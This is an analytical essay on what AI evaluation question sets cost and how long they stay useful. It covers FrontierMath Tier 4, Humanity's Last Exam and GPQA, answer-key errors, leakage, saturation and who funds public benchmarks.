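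The assumption that checkers never reject a sound question is probably the least realistic, since many specialists can't solve these questions. If a checker wrongly rejected half of the sound questions in the 95% case, the error rate after one check would be 14%, and the commissioner would lose 245 questions it had paid for. Letting the writer rebut a rejection, as in the organisers' audits, can save some of those questions, but it takes more time from both the writer and the checker.

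### Using AI models to find errors

Models are already cheap enough to run on every question in a set. Epoch limits each attempt at a FrontierMath problem to a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, one attempt at all 350 problems would cost no more than $7,000. Paying experts $50 an hour to spend eight hours on each problem would cost $140,000.

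The saving is smaller once experts have to review the flagged problems. If they spent the same eight hours on each of the roughly 117 problems in the flagged third, their work would cost about $47,000, bringing the total to about $54,000. That is still less than half the price of an audit by experts alone, though such an audit might find errors that the models miss. Epoch's final count was 147, about 30 more than the AI-assisted review had flagged in May. Either later work found faults that the first pass missed, or Epoch also corrected some faults that were not fatal.

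The evidence that models help to find errors is fairly strong. Before the AI-assisted review, Epoch knew of errors in 2% of the problems, and Digital Applied reports that early human reviews had suggested a rate of about 5%. The AI-assisted review raised the known share to a third within a few months. There is much less evidence on cost. No one seems to have had experts and models check the same question set separately, then published how many hours each took, what each cost and what share of the errors each found.

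When a set is new, a model's disagreement with a reference answer is also a poor sign that the answer is wrong. The filter has just selected questions on which the models disagree with the writer, so disagreement can't separate wrong answers from hard questions. It becomes useful only when a better model is available. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 290 of them with wrong reference answers, a model that solves 10% of the sound questions disagrees with the reference answer on 929 questions, and 31% of those answers are wrong. A model that solves 90% of the sound questions disagrees on only 361, and 80% of those answers are wrong.

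If an expert needs four hours at $50 an hour to settle each disagreement, finding one error costs about $640 with the weaker model and $250 with the stronger one. An audit therefore gets cheaper as models improve, but by then the set is becoming too easy for the best of them. A commissioner that wants a reliable set at release has to pay experts for most of the checking.

Agreement between models can help somewhat earlier. If several models from different developers agree on an answer that differs from the reference, an expert has good reason to check that question first. The models' stated confidence might help too. On the revised questions, Zhai and colleagues found that the mismatch between GPT-5.2's confidence and accuracy fell from 63 to 28 points after the corrections. Before then, the model often got no credit for confident answers, some of which were correct.

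Relying on models to find errors also creates a conflict of interest. If GPT-5.5 found many of FrontierMath's errors, as the unsourced commentary claims, a model from the company that paid for the set helped to correct a test of its own ability. A model is most likely to flag questions it was marked wrong on, so even if every correction is valid, its score benefits more than a rival's. Experts reviewing the flags may also be persuaded by a fluent but wrong solution. They could avoid this by solving each flagged question before seeing the model's answer or the official one, but that costs as much as an ordinary independent check.

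Leaked answers would make it harder to find errors by checking where models' answers differ from the reference answers, because a model that has memorised a public set's reference answers can reproduce the wrong ones too.

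## How long a question set stays useful

A question set is useful for as long as its scores show how capable the best models are and which of them is ahead. Two things can end that period, saturation and leakage into training data. Saturation is visible in the scores, but leakage is harder to see because a model that has memorised an answer gets the same mark as one that has worked it out.

A question set's useful life has no exact start or end date. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, said on its podcast that GPQA, the PhD-level science set from late 2023, was not really saturated until the winter of 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, kept the set's Diamond version in its composite index until 4 September 2026. So GPQA lasted about two years by Burnham's judgement and almost three by Artificial Analysis's.

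Dating a leak is even harder. Humanity's Last Exam published its questions and answers in January 2025, so by a strict definition it stopped being useful the day it was released. In practice, people keep using a public set until they suspect that memorised answers are raising the scores.

### Three score histories

| Set | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 39% (November 2023) | 92% (about two years later) | About 24 months |
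| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, corrected set (September 2026) | 14 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 61.4%, text-only questions (September 2026) | 20 months |

Burnham attributes how long GPQA stayed useful to the effort that went into it. Several experts reviewed each question, and specialists tried questions from one another's fields, which showed that the chemistry questions, for instance, were hard even for physicists. The questions were also meant to be "Google-proof", so that someone with full web access couldn't simply look up the answer. Scores jumped when OpenAI released o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, but they still had room to rise on GPQA, unlike on some mathematics sets that were supposed to be hard.

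Scores on GPQA Diamond now leave little room for improvement. Mercor, a company that supplies expert data, reports a top score of 94.2% on the set's 198 questions on its *GPQA Diamond* page. With that many questions, the standard error of the difference between scores of 92% and 94.2% is about 2.5 points, so the set can't distinguish two models with those scores.

Scores on Tier 4 rose much faster. In the autumn of 2025, Epoch AI tested three models in their most expensive settings, and GPT-5 Pro set the record at 13%, or six of the 48 private problems. A second run also solved six, and the two runs together solved eight different problems. Before Epoch corrected the set in June 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38% and Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician had reached 48%.

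GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on the corrected set, which matches 40 of its 41 private problems. According to QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrected version stayed useful for only about three months. Part of the rise in scores came from the corrections, because some of the faulty problems had been impossible to get right.

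Scores on Humanity's Last Exam made their first big jump within weeks of its release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research, an agent that could spend up to half an hour on a question, scored 26.6%, compared with about 9% for the previous leaders. The agent could also search the web, so the gap partly reflects its tools. The organisers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score in February 2026 was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

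The 61.4% from September excludes questions with images. Artificial Analysis, for example, uses 2,158 of the 2,500 questions so that it can compare models that don't accept images. On Phan and colleagues' leaderboard for the full set, the top score in late November 2026 was 54.8%, and the fifth-best was 44.5%. The top score is lower than September's because it covers different questions, and perhaps different models. Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is about 0.34 for the two full-set scores, far below the 0.84 for the illustrative set with scores of 92% and 88%.

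But that index ignores the exam's highest achievable score, which is well below 100%. If 15% to 26% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 74% to 85%, and the best model's 61.4% is already 72% to 83% of that. At the average rate of improvement since the exam's release, roughly 2.7 points a month, the best model would reach 74% early in 2027. This projection is rough because it mixes scores on the full set with scores on the text-only part.

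Some users have already replaced the exam. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched its index to HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists both the original exam and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests. HLE-Diamond may not stay useful for long either. It came out on 22 September, and by late 2026 the best model had scored 80.2%.

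### Cost per month of use

Dividing a set's cost by the number of months it stayed useful gives a simple monthly price for a working test. If Epoch paid the full reward for every Tier 4 problem, its fees came to $375,000, or about $27,000 a month over 14 months. The exam's $500,000 prize pool comes to $25,000 a month over its first 20 months.

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
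| Fees or prizes | $375,000 (hypothetical) | $500,000 (advertised) |
| Months counted | 14, to saturation | 20, not yet saturated |
| Cost per month | $27,000 | $25,000 |
| Cost per question per month | $536 | $10 |
| Cost per sound question per month | $864 | $12–14 |
| Standard error of a 50% score | 7 points | 1 point |

The monthly figures are close largely by coincidence. Both leave out staff, software and model runs. The Tier 4 figure also leaves out travel, the Berkeley meeting and the audit that repaired the set. The exam's figure leaves out reviewers' pay, which by the earlier estimate would raise it to between $35,000 and $48,000 a month. That total would still omit the work of hundreds of contributors who won nothing, and a commissioner with a less famous project might have to pay for that work.

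The two sums also paid for different things. The exam covers dozens of subjects, and its 2,500 questions can separate models whose scores are only a few points apart, if errors in the answer key affect those models equally. Tier 4 covers one subject with a few dozen problems, so its scores are much less precise. But those problems take experts weeks, so they can reveal something about a model's ability to do research mathematics that thousands of shorter questions can't.

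Any university or start-up can download the exam and run it every day, but most developers had to go through Epoch to use Tier 4.

The result also depends heavily on which months count as useful. If Tier 4's useful life began only when Epoch corrected it, the same fees come to about $125,000 a month. That figure is too high, because the faulty version ranked models in much the same order. The exam's monthly cost will keep falling as long as people find its scores informative.

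### Whether harder questions last longer

Among these three sets, the harder and more expensive questions did not stay useful longer. Tier 4's problems were by far the hardest and cost $7,500 each, compared with an average of $200 for the exam's questions, yet models saturated Tier 4 in 14 months. GPQA's graduate-level questions lasted about two years, and the exam remained unsaturated after 20 months.

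Three sets are too few to settle the matter, and they started at different times. GPQA came out before reasoning models existed, so progress on it was slower at first. Tier 4 came out when reasoning models were improving quickly, but it still separated the best models well into 2026, later than GPQA did. Harder questions may delay the date of saturation without adding many months to the life of a set that starts later.

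Comparing FrontierMath's own tiers removes some of these differences, because the subject and the organiser are the same. The advertised fee for Tier 4 was 7.5 to 25 times the fee for the cheaper tiers. Before the June 2026 corrections, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the cheaper tiers and 38% on Tier 4, a gap of 12 points. Tier 4 has only 48 problems, so the standard error of that gap is about 8 points, and the true difference could be negligible or more than twice as large.

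Paying for questions that people find difficult is probably the wrong way to keep a set useful for longer. A model that can draw on the literature and run thousands of calculations may quickly solve a problem that takes a mathematician three weeks. Covering a variety of subjects might help more. One advance in mathematical reasoning can improve results on every Tier 4 problem at once, but the exam also covers history, anatomy and engineering, where the same advance may do little.

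Wrong reference answers may also explain the exam's long life. Questions with wrong answers never become easy, so a set with many of them can look unsaturated indefinitely. If Tier 4's 19 faulty problems had all been impossible to get right and Epoch had left them unchanged, a perfect model would have scored 62%, almost the same as the best text-only score on the exam. Tier 4 would then have looked far from saturated, and its cost per month would have kept falling. A commissioner that judges a question set only by months until saturation therefore favors sets with errors.

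GPQA is a better example of a question set that lasted, because models' scores on it rose so high. A score of 94.2% suggests that at most about 6% of the reference answers are wrong, assuming the model hasn't memorised wrong answers. This fits Burnham's view that repeated review was worth the money, but it doesn't prove that review made the set last. The subject, the start date and the web-resistant questions could all have contributed.

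### What secrecy buys and what it costs

Keeping a question set private can delay leakage but not saturation. Tier 4 was private, and it stopped being useful because models learned to solve its problems, not because of any known leak. GPQA was public and stayed useful longer.

Keeping questions private makes a score easier to believe, especially when a model has access to the web. Epoch let models search for mathematics papers during its Tier 4 tests because the problems weren't online. The exam's organisers had to find questions that a search could answer, so they compared models with and without search and inspected each question that only the searching model got right. This procedure works before publication, but once a question and its answer are on the web, a model with search may find both.

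A common compromise is to publish most of a set and hold some questions back, as Phan and colleagues did with the exam. But their leaderboard shows no scores for the held-back questions, so readers can't use them to judge whether the public scores are inflated.

The reserve also has to be large. Suppose a set has 2,500 public questions and 500 private ones, and a model scores about 50% on both. The standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so a leak that added three points to the public score would usually go unnoticed. For Tier 4, where OpenAI had 28 of the private problems and Epoch withheld 20, the standard error at the same score is nearly 15 points. GPT-5 Pro's two runs solved three of OpenAI's 28 and five of the withheld 20. Stored answers would have raised the score on OpenAI's 28 instead, but eight solved problems are weak evidence either way.

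Commissioners can also draw on questions they have held back. On 17 September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a version of HLE-Rolling, the exam's continually updated successor, that replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. This makes the successor harder without commissioning new questions, but the organisers can use each held-out question this way only once.

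Artificial Analysis has tripled the share of its index that comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers, partly to stop developers from gaming the index. The share was 20% before September 2026, 40% after that month's update and 60% from late October. In the October version, the best model's lead over the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download, or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12. Open models may have benefited more from public tests, but Artificial Analysis also added two tests, upgraded three and removed three at the same time, so the wider gap could just as easily come from the new mix of tasks.

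Outsiders can't find mistakes in a secret question set. FutureHouse's audit of the public exam appeared six months after release. FrontierMath's first tiers had been in use for about 18 months before Epoch reported fatal errors in a third of the problems, even though Epoch had access to everything. More outside readers might have found many of the errors sooner. Withholding only the answers is a partial solution. Specialists can then read the questions, object to unclear wording and work out their own answers, although they still need the organiser to tell them whether those answers match. But developers can also write their own solutions and train on them.

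### What a saturated set can still tell us

Burnham thinks a question set is valuable even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a measured result. A developer or policymaker who was unsure whether models could do a certain kind of task now knows that they can. He thinks it is fair to conclude from GPQA that a leading model can solve a self-contained science problem at graduate level, including one that needs an expert in the field.

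A saturated set can also distinguish between weaker models. HLE-Diamond's scores in late 2026 ranged from 8.8% to 80.2%, so even if the leaders reach its ceiling, the set could still help someone choose a small, cheap model. Organisers can sometimes get more out of old questions by marking them more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, grouped in families of four closely related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their scores spread out to between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

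It is unclear whether this would work for expert-written questions. The prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* are easy for people, and most of the remaining failures involved reading images. Writing three sound variants of a research-level problem could cost nearly as much as writing three new problems.

Burnham's argument also has limits. Once a set has shown that models have mastered a task, the next model's 95% adds very little. If a public set's answers have leaked, a high score may not show mastery at all. The test also differs from the work it is supposed to represent. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds test sets at Epoch, said on the same podcast that in 2020 he would have expected a model with 50% on GPQA to have a far larger effect on the economy than such models had. Burnham replied that people had expected too much from tests, and that the effects have been large anyway, given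 the investment and revenue that AI now attracts.

The argument is most persuasive to a commissioner when nobody knows how well models will do. If a quick trial already shows that they solve nearly every draft question, spending another $375,000 to finish the set buys little more than a precise score.

### The months before release

Useful life starts at release, but models don't wait for the set to be finished. Suppose that questions that defeat today's models will stay hard enough for *L* months, and that the commissioner needs *b* more months to check and publish them. The set is then useful for *L* − *b* months. If it costs *C*, the cost per useful month is

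C/(L − b).

With *C* = $375,000 and *L* = 18 months, a three-month delay brings the cost to $25,000 per month of use. A nine-month delay brings it to about $42,000, though total spending is the same. Delay raises the monthly cost fastest when *L* is short, which makes thorough checking hard to schedule. Skipping the checks isn't a real saving, because errors may then be corrected late. FrontierMath's corrections came almost a year after Tier 4's launch, when most of its useful life had passed.

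Adamczewski expected MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks he developed at Epoch, to be very hard, but models had saturated many of the early tasks before he finished it. To finish sooner, he suggests hiring more people for work that can proceed in parallel and using AI to speed up the rest. He guesses, without much confidence, that AI doubles his own speed.

Writing questions is easy to divide among many people, but review is harder to spread out, at least in small organisations. For example, Burnham personally reviews every problem in one of Epoch's newer mathematics collections. A higher fee might bring in more drafts, but they would have to wait for his review.

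Burnham recommends trying a task by hand on a current model before building anything, then releasing a small, difficult sample early. If models solve the sample, the commissioner can abandon the project before paying for the rest. But a score of 50% on 20 questions has a standard error of 11 points, so a sample that small can show that a task is far too easy or far too hard but can't reliably rank models of similar ability.

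## Whether harder questions must cost more

If each new question set has to be harder than the last, and harder questions cost more to write, testing the best models will keep getting more expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026) build an economic model of this problem in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They conclude that the cost of replacing worn-out questions rises at an increasing rate and that private funders will buy too few replacements.

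### The argument step by step

Esposito and Zhang start with how well a single question separates the best models, which they call its discriminating power:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z).

Here θ is the question's difficulty and *c* is the capability of the best models, measured on the same scale. The function φ is highest when the two are equal and falls as the question gets easier or harder than that, because a question that all the leading models solve, or all fail, doesn't distinguish between them. The term *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. At *z* = 1 the question is useless at any difficulty.

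The paper does not specify the exact shape of φ. If it is the bell curve exp(−x²), a secret question that matches the best models perfectly has a discriminating power of 1. That falls to 0.37 after capability rises by one unit, and to 0.02 after two.

Questions matched to current models' abilities can quickly become too easy. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a set of questions about Taiwan, chosen so that the models available on 24 August 2026 would mostly score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard scored above that range, and the best reached 91.6%. The questions still ranked mid-level models correctly, so they had lost their value only for comparing the top models.

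To keep comparing the leaders, a commissioner needs new questions whose difficulty, θ, is close to the new, higher *c*. Esposito and Zhang write C(θ) for the lowest cost of producing such a question at a given θ. They assume that harder questions cost more (C′ > 0) and that each additional unit of difficulty costs more than the one before (C″ > 0). A replacement question then costs about C(c), which rises faster and faster as models improve.

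They argue that the curve steepens because good writers are scarce. Writing a question at the limit of what models can do takes deep knowledge of the field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, experience of how models fail, and skill in designing tests. Few people have all four. In their view, ten thousand less expert writers can't replace a hundred excellent ones, because the larger group would mostly produce more easy and medium questions.

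The paper's Proposition 3, as printed, gives C″ > 0 as the condition for the replacement cost to rise with capability and C‴ > 0 as the condition for it to rise convexly, that is, at an increasing rate. Both conditions are one derivative too high. The cost rises if C′ > 0, and it rises convexly if C″ > 0. This is probably a slip, since the paper gives the right condition for convexity elsewhere, and it doesn't damage the argument.

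The model assumes that cost rises at an increasing rate, so it can't be evidence that it does. Whether the rate increases also depends on how difficulty is measured. Suppose a question of difficulty θ costs $50 × 2^θ, so that the price doubles from $50 to $100, $200 and $400 with each unit of difficulty. That curve is convex. But if we measure the difficulty of the same questions by the hours a writer needs, and the hourly wage stays the same, the cost becomes a straight line. Difficulty has no natural unit, so calling the curve "convex" is of little use to a commissioner until someone specifies the scale and how fast models move along it.

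I would also question whether one scale is enough.

A question can be hard for a model without being expensive for a person to write, but the argument relies on the two being the same. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham described the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork. Models were failing it badly at the time. One, asked to draw the Superman logo in a graphics program, produced an unrecognisable blob. Such a task needs no elite expert, and the client had already accepted a human's finished work, which serves as the reference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, also concludes that successive tests are built for different goals and don't fit on a single, unchanging scale of difficulty.

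The yearly bill also depends on how often questions need replacing. If a set has *N* questions and lasts *L* years, keeping it fresh costs about

N × C(c)/L

a year. A set of 500 questions at $200 each costs $50,000 a year if it lasts two years and $100,000 if it lasts one, with no change in the price of a question. Whether sets really are wearing out faster is still unknown. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, an answer would require a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated score histories and estimates of uncertainty.

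### The pay data from micro1

Esposito and Zhang's evidence of scarcity comes from micro1, a company that recruits and vets professionals for AI training and evaluation work. Their data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost no premium.

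Esposito and Zhang also sorted the tasks into four equal groups by difficulty. After they adjusted for field, credentials and experience, the premium in the hardest group was about 28 percentage points higher than in the easiest. Their difficulty score includes the time a task takes, so some of that gap could be pay for long or tedious work. They report that the gap stays large when they also adjust for time, but they don't say how large.

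These figures support the claim that harder work pays better per hour. They are much weaker evidence that the cost curve gets steeper, because a gap between the top and bottom groups gives only two points, and a straight line fits any two points. The tasks also include many kinds of AI training and evaluation work, so the premium for writing test questions could be higher or lower.

The data come from an unpublished manuscript that Esposito and Zhang wrote with Ali Ansari, micro1's founder and chief executive, and Ava Fitoussy of the University of California, Berkeley. micro1's page for the manuscript lists Esposito as the company's chief economist and Zhang as a Harvard researcher. In a companion paper, *No Last Mile*, the same four people (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) argue that demand for human work on AI data will persist even as models improve. Ansari (2026), in *Human data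 will be a $1 trillion/year market*, suggests that yearly spending on such work could eventually pass $1 trillion.

A company that supplies experts benefits if customers believe experts are scarce and will stay necessary. Outsiders can't yet check the pay data, though the company's interest doesn't make the data wrong.

### From $48 to $7,500

The premiums in hourly pay are far too small to explain the range of fees. The WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge cost about $48 each in 2024, and a year later Epoch offered $7,500 for a Tier 4 problem, 156 times as much. If hourly pay were the only difference and WMDP writers earned $50 an hour, Tier 4 writers would have to earn about $7,800 an hour.

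The table divides the difference in cost into hourly pay, the share of drafts that earn the reward, and hours of work. It assumes pay of $50 an hour for the WMDP questions and 28% more for Tier 4. It also assumes that one Tier 4 draft in three earns the reward, which was the rate at the Berkeley meeting if each of the 30 participants brought one problem. Hours of work account for the rest of the difference.

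| | WMDP question | Tier 4 problem | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $50 | $64 | 1.28 |
| Drafts per successful question | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Hours per draft | About 1 | 39 | 41 |
| Money per successful question | $48 | $7,500 | 156 |

On these assumptions, most of the difference comes from longer work, a good part from rejection, and very little from the premium. A working week per draft is plausible, given Epoch AI's estimate that Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks. If a mathematician's time is worth $150 an hour before the premium, the estimate falls to 13 hours per draft, but time is still the largest factor.

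The result is consistent with harder questions costing more, because C(θ) includes the writer's hours as well as the hourly rate. But it does change the likely remedy. If costs rise because only a few people can do the work, extra money mostly raises their pay, whereas if the work simply takes longer, extra money can buy more hours from a larger group.

The design of the reward also matters, because Epoch paid only for problems that o4-mini failed to solve. A writer who expects $2,500 per attempt needs a reward of $7,500 if one attempt in three succeeds and $30,000 if one in twelve does. Better models make success rarer, so the reward has to rise steeply even if each attempt takes as long as before and writers earn no scarcity premium. This seems a stronger reason to expect rising costs than the micro1 data. Better models also fail fewer sound questions, so a higher share of the questions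 they fail have incorrect answer keys, and finding each sound one takes more checks.

On the other hand, C(θ) is a minimum, and a posted reward may be well above it. The mathematicians who accepted Epoch's terms might have accepted less. Epoch set the same fee for every successful problem, so readers can't infer from it how much more the hardest problem cost than the easiest.

Demand from AI training could also raise prices even if the questions got no harder. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few cost $20,000. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on the simulated settings where models practise. An employee of one supplier estimated that requests for training outnumbered requests for tests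 by 10 or 20 to one.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* predicts that developers will soon pay much more per task to get better ones. Mechanize builds such tasks and would benefit from higher prices, but its reasoning is sensible. It estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each training task, and a bad task wastes that money.

Barber and Denain's interviews also cast some doubt on whether experts are scarce. One founder said that finding them wasn't very hard, but managing them and controlling quality was. Research mathematicians may be harder to find, but in many fields the expensive part could be supervision, which none of the fees in the table includes.

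### Fees by year

Fees listed by year seem to rise steeply from 2022 to 2025 only when cheaper recent sets are left out. For example, each question in *PLawBench* (2026), which tests models on Chinese legal work, took experts about three hours, at an estimated labour cost of just over 100 yuan, or about $14.

| When | Questions | Money per question | What earned the money | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
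| 2022 | Crowd-written reading questions | $2–3 | A question, plus a bonus if a model failed it | Reported payment |
| 2024 | WMDP | About $48 | Writing and checks | Arithmetic from a reported total |
| 2024 | Humanity's Last Exam | $909 on average | A place among the best 550 questions | Arithmetic from an advertised pool |
| About 2024 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | $300–1,000 | A problem, priced by quality | Advertised rate, reported by flying buttress on LessWrong |
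| Early 2025 | Snorkel AI, physics | $50 | An accepted question | Advertised rate |
| 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | $7,500 | A problem that defeated o4-mini | Reported offer |
| 2025 | *ELAIPBench* | About $13 | A question, plus bonuses for quality | Arithmetic from published rules |
| Late 2025 | Soohak | $36–3,623 | An accepted question, priced by level | Reported payment |
| 2026 | *PLawBench* | More than $14 | About three hours of work | Team's estimate of labour cost |

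The highest figure in 2025 was almost 580 times the lowest, a much bigger spread than the 156-fold increase from WMDP to Tier 4, so the year explains little. Some dates are also publication dates, and the writers may have written the questions months earlier.

FrontierMath's tiers offer the closest thing to a fair comparison because they share an organiser and a subject, but the later problems were meant to be harder, and their writers also had to beat a particular model. The WMDP and Snorkel fees are almost identical, but only the WMDP figure includes checks. Wages differ too. If the *PLawBench* estimate is close to the true cost, its legal experts' time was worth about $5 an hour, a tenth of what Snorkel advertised to physicists.

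A consistent price series would track the cost of commissioning the same kind of question set every year, with questions in one field that that year's best model gets wrong, the same checks and the same payment rule. It would also record the hours worked and the drafts rejected. Nobody seems to have published one. Esposito and Zhang propose a shared "benchmark observatory" to track difficulty, leaks and the people who write questions, but it would also need to collect fees and hours to settle whether prices are rising.

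### Whether the answers are worth more

Epoch's Tom Adamczewski accepts that tests cost more to make as models become capable of more impressive tasks. He thinks the value of a test may rise just as fast, because it matters more to know what a powerful system can and can't do. If every existing test were saturated, he argues, the one team with a working test would have something extremely valuable.

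Burnham suggests comparing the budget for tests with the revenue of AI companies. On that view, a bill of several million dollars isn't alarming if the industry's revenue has grown faster than the cost of tests. He also points out that people built harder tests after two earlier jumps in ability, around GPT-4 and then with the first reasoning models. He thinks that if someone spends half a day trying to get a model to do a useful task and it still fails, that task could become a test.

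Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The hypothetical $375,000 in Tier 4 fees is about 0.002% of that, but 7.5% of everything Epoch spent in 2025. If fees rose tenfold, they would take up three quarters of a budget the size of Epoch's but would still equal only about 0.02% of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing.

A comparison with industry revenue therefore shows only that someone can afford the tests, not that independent evaluators can. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the overall cost of running benchmarks is rising, probably because newer models are larger and reason for longer, even though the cost of a given level of performance is falling. A single run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, costs thousands of dollars for some models, which is a burden for small academic groups even when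 someone else has paid for the questions.

Epoch also sells evaluation work to AI companies, so Burnham and Adamczewski have a financial reason to think tests are worth the money. Their claim about value is harder to check than the claim about costs, because fees are recorded but nobody has put a price on a decision that a test score improved.

### Help from AI models

AI tools might make questions cheaper to produce at every level of difficulty. Adamczewski guesses that they double his speed but warns that people are bad at estimating this, and Burnham gave a similar answer. Both were talking mainly about technical work, such as writing the software around the tasks. For a set of chess puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code, and Burnham told it what was wrong with the puzzles after looking at them.

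Doubling the speed halves the cost only if it applies to all the work. If it applies to half, the total time falls by a quarter. Even a full halving would be a one-off gain, cancelling out one unit of progress by the models in the earlier example, where the price doubled with each unit of difficulty. After that, prices would stay level only if the tools kept improving as fast as questions got more expensive.

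Burnham thinks the bottleneck for the hardest sets is coming up with tasks. Epoch's newest collection needs unsolved mathematics problems that are interesting and have solutions a computer can check, and he hasn't been impressed by the ones models suggest. Adamczewski has had a similar experience with programming tasks, though he finds it useful to choose from a long list that a model produces. Newer models already make better suggestions. Burnham guessed that it would be six months to three years, probably nearer three, before someone could simply ask an AI for a test in a given field and get a good one.

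Simpler questions are already extremely cheap to produce. *MMBench-Live* (2026) describes an automated system that updates a set of about 6,000 questions on images in one to two hours for about $30, or half a cent per question. People checked samples and found 96% of the answers correct. The paper compares this with thousands to tens of thousands of dollars for manual work, in most cases at most a few dollars per question. The saving is therefore relative to crowd-written questions, and it is weak evidence of what could be saved on problems that would take a mathematician a week to write.

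*EternalMath* applies automation to published theorems, which are harder material, and uses people mainly to audit the results. Mathematicians had to prove those theorems first, but others had already funded that work.

Cheap questions may become saturated sooner. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated sets resisted saturation better, but the groups they compared also differed in age. Older sets are more likely to be saturated, so the advantage may not come from the experts. If automated sets last half as long but cost a hundredth as much, they are still better value where they can measure the same ability.

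### Who pays for a test that everyone can use

Esposito and Zhang's other main claim is that private funders spend too little on good tests. A test that becomes a public standard is what economists call a public good, because one group's use of it doesn't stop another's and it is hard to keep anyone from benefiting. Regulators, customers and rival developers all learn from the scores, but the funder pays the full cost.

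In the model, society would choose the level of spending that maximises V − K, where V is the total value of the test and K is its cost. A private funder receives only a share α of the value, so it maximises αV − K and spends less. Suppose that spending *I* million dollars produces benefits of 2√*I* million dollars. The best amount for society is then $1 million. A funder that receives half the benefit would spend only $250,000, and one that receives a tenth would spend $10,000.

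OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath fits the model, even though a private company funded one of the most expensive sets known. OpenAI got ownership of the first 300 problems and access to most of the solutions, which its competitors did not. In the model's terms, OpenAI's α was larger because the set was only partly a public good. The unequal access brought in money but made some outsiders trust the results less.

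Companies also pay for exclusivity when they buy training tasks. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive task costs four to five times as much as one the supplier can sell to several customers. This ratio doesn't measure α directly, because part of the premium may compensate the supplier for lost sales.

A sponsor may also influence what a test measures. Esposito and Zhang argue that companies gain by steering tests towards their own strengths, and that influencing which questions are included is enough to do this. FrontierMath provides no clear evidence of such steering. Mathematics suited OpenAI's reasoning models, but Barber and Denain say that training for such models originally focused on mathematics and coding across the industry.

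Epoch AI has tried a different arrangement for FrontierMath: Open Problems, its collection of unsolved problems. Epoch's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch alone owns the collection and that anyone can buy access to the programs that check solutions. The proceeds help cover the cost, which is mostly mathematicians' pay. When the collection launched in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. Epoch also planned to test the main models from Anthropic and Google, so those companies could learn their models' results without buying access.

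The public-good argument predicts this, but one customer list from launch day is weak evidence. Anthropic and Google may have preferred their own tests. Burnham assumes that the large developers have well-funded internal tests. If he is right, private spending on measurement could be high while spending on tests the public can learn from stays low.

Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund independent institutes that keep their current questions secret but publish how they choose writers, check for leaks and retire old questions. Public money already pays for some sets, such as Soohak in South Korea. How much more a government should spend depends on the value of one more hard question and the share of that value a private funder receives. Esposito and Zhang say nobody has yet measured either.

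## Hard tests that need no commissioned answer

Esposito and Zhang's cost curve applies to questions whose writers know the answers. Some test makers no longer pay writers for answers. They use unsolved problems, existing software or questions written by an AI model, and some pay people to judge the finished work. These tests cost less to build, but most cost more to run, and each leaves something unmeasured.

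### Unsolved problems with a verifier

A commissioner does not need a reference answer if a program can check whether a solution is correct. Each problem in Epoch's collection FrontierMath: Open Problems comes with such a program, called a verifier. One problem asked for a polynomial with a particular, very rare kind of symmetry. The verifier could check a candidate quickly, but no known method could find such a polynomial when Epoch set the problem.

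In its call for contributors, Epoch AI asks for problems that at least two professional mathematicians have tried to solve and whose solutions a laptop can check in under an hour. If Epoch accepts a proposal, it pays the contributor for a write-up of the problem's history and significance, an exact statement to give to AI models, and a program that verifies solutions, with documentation and test cases. The pay usually depends on how complex the verifier is, but Epoch gives no amounts. Pay probably varies widely, because some verifiers only check whole-number solutions to an equation while others need specialised mathematical software.

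The contributor no longer has to solve the problem, and nobody has to pay a second expert to solve it independently. Leaks also matter less, because at first there is no solution to leak. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was still the only buyer of access to the verifiers in mid-September 2026. Epoch AI does not state a price.

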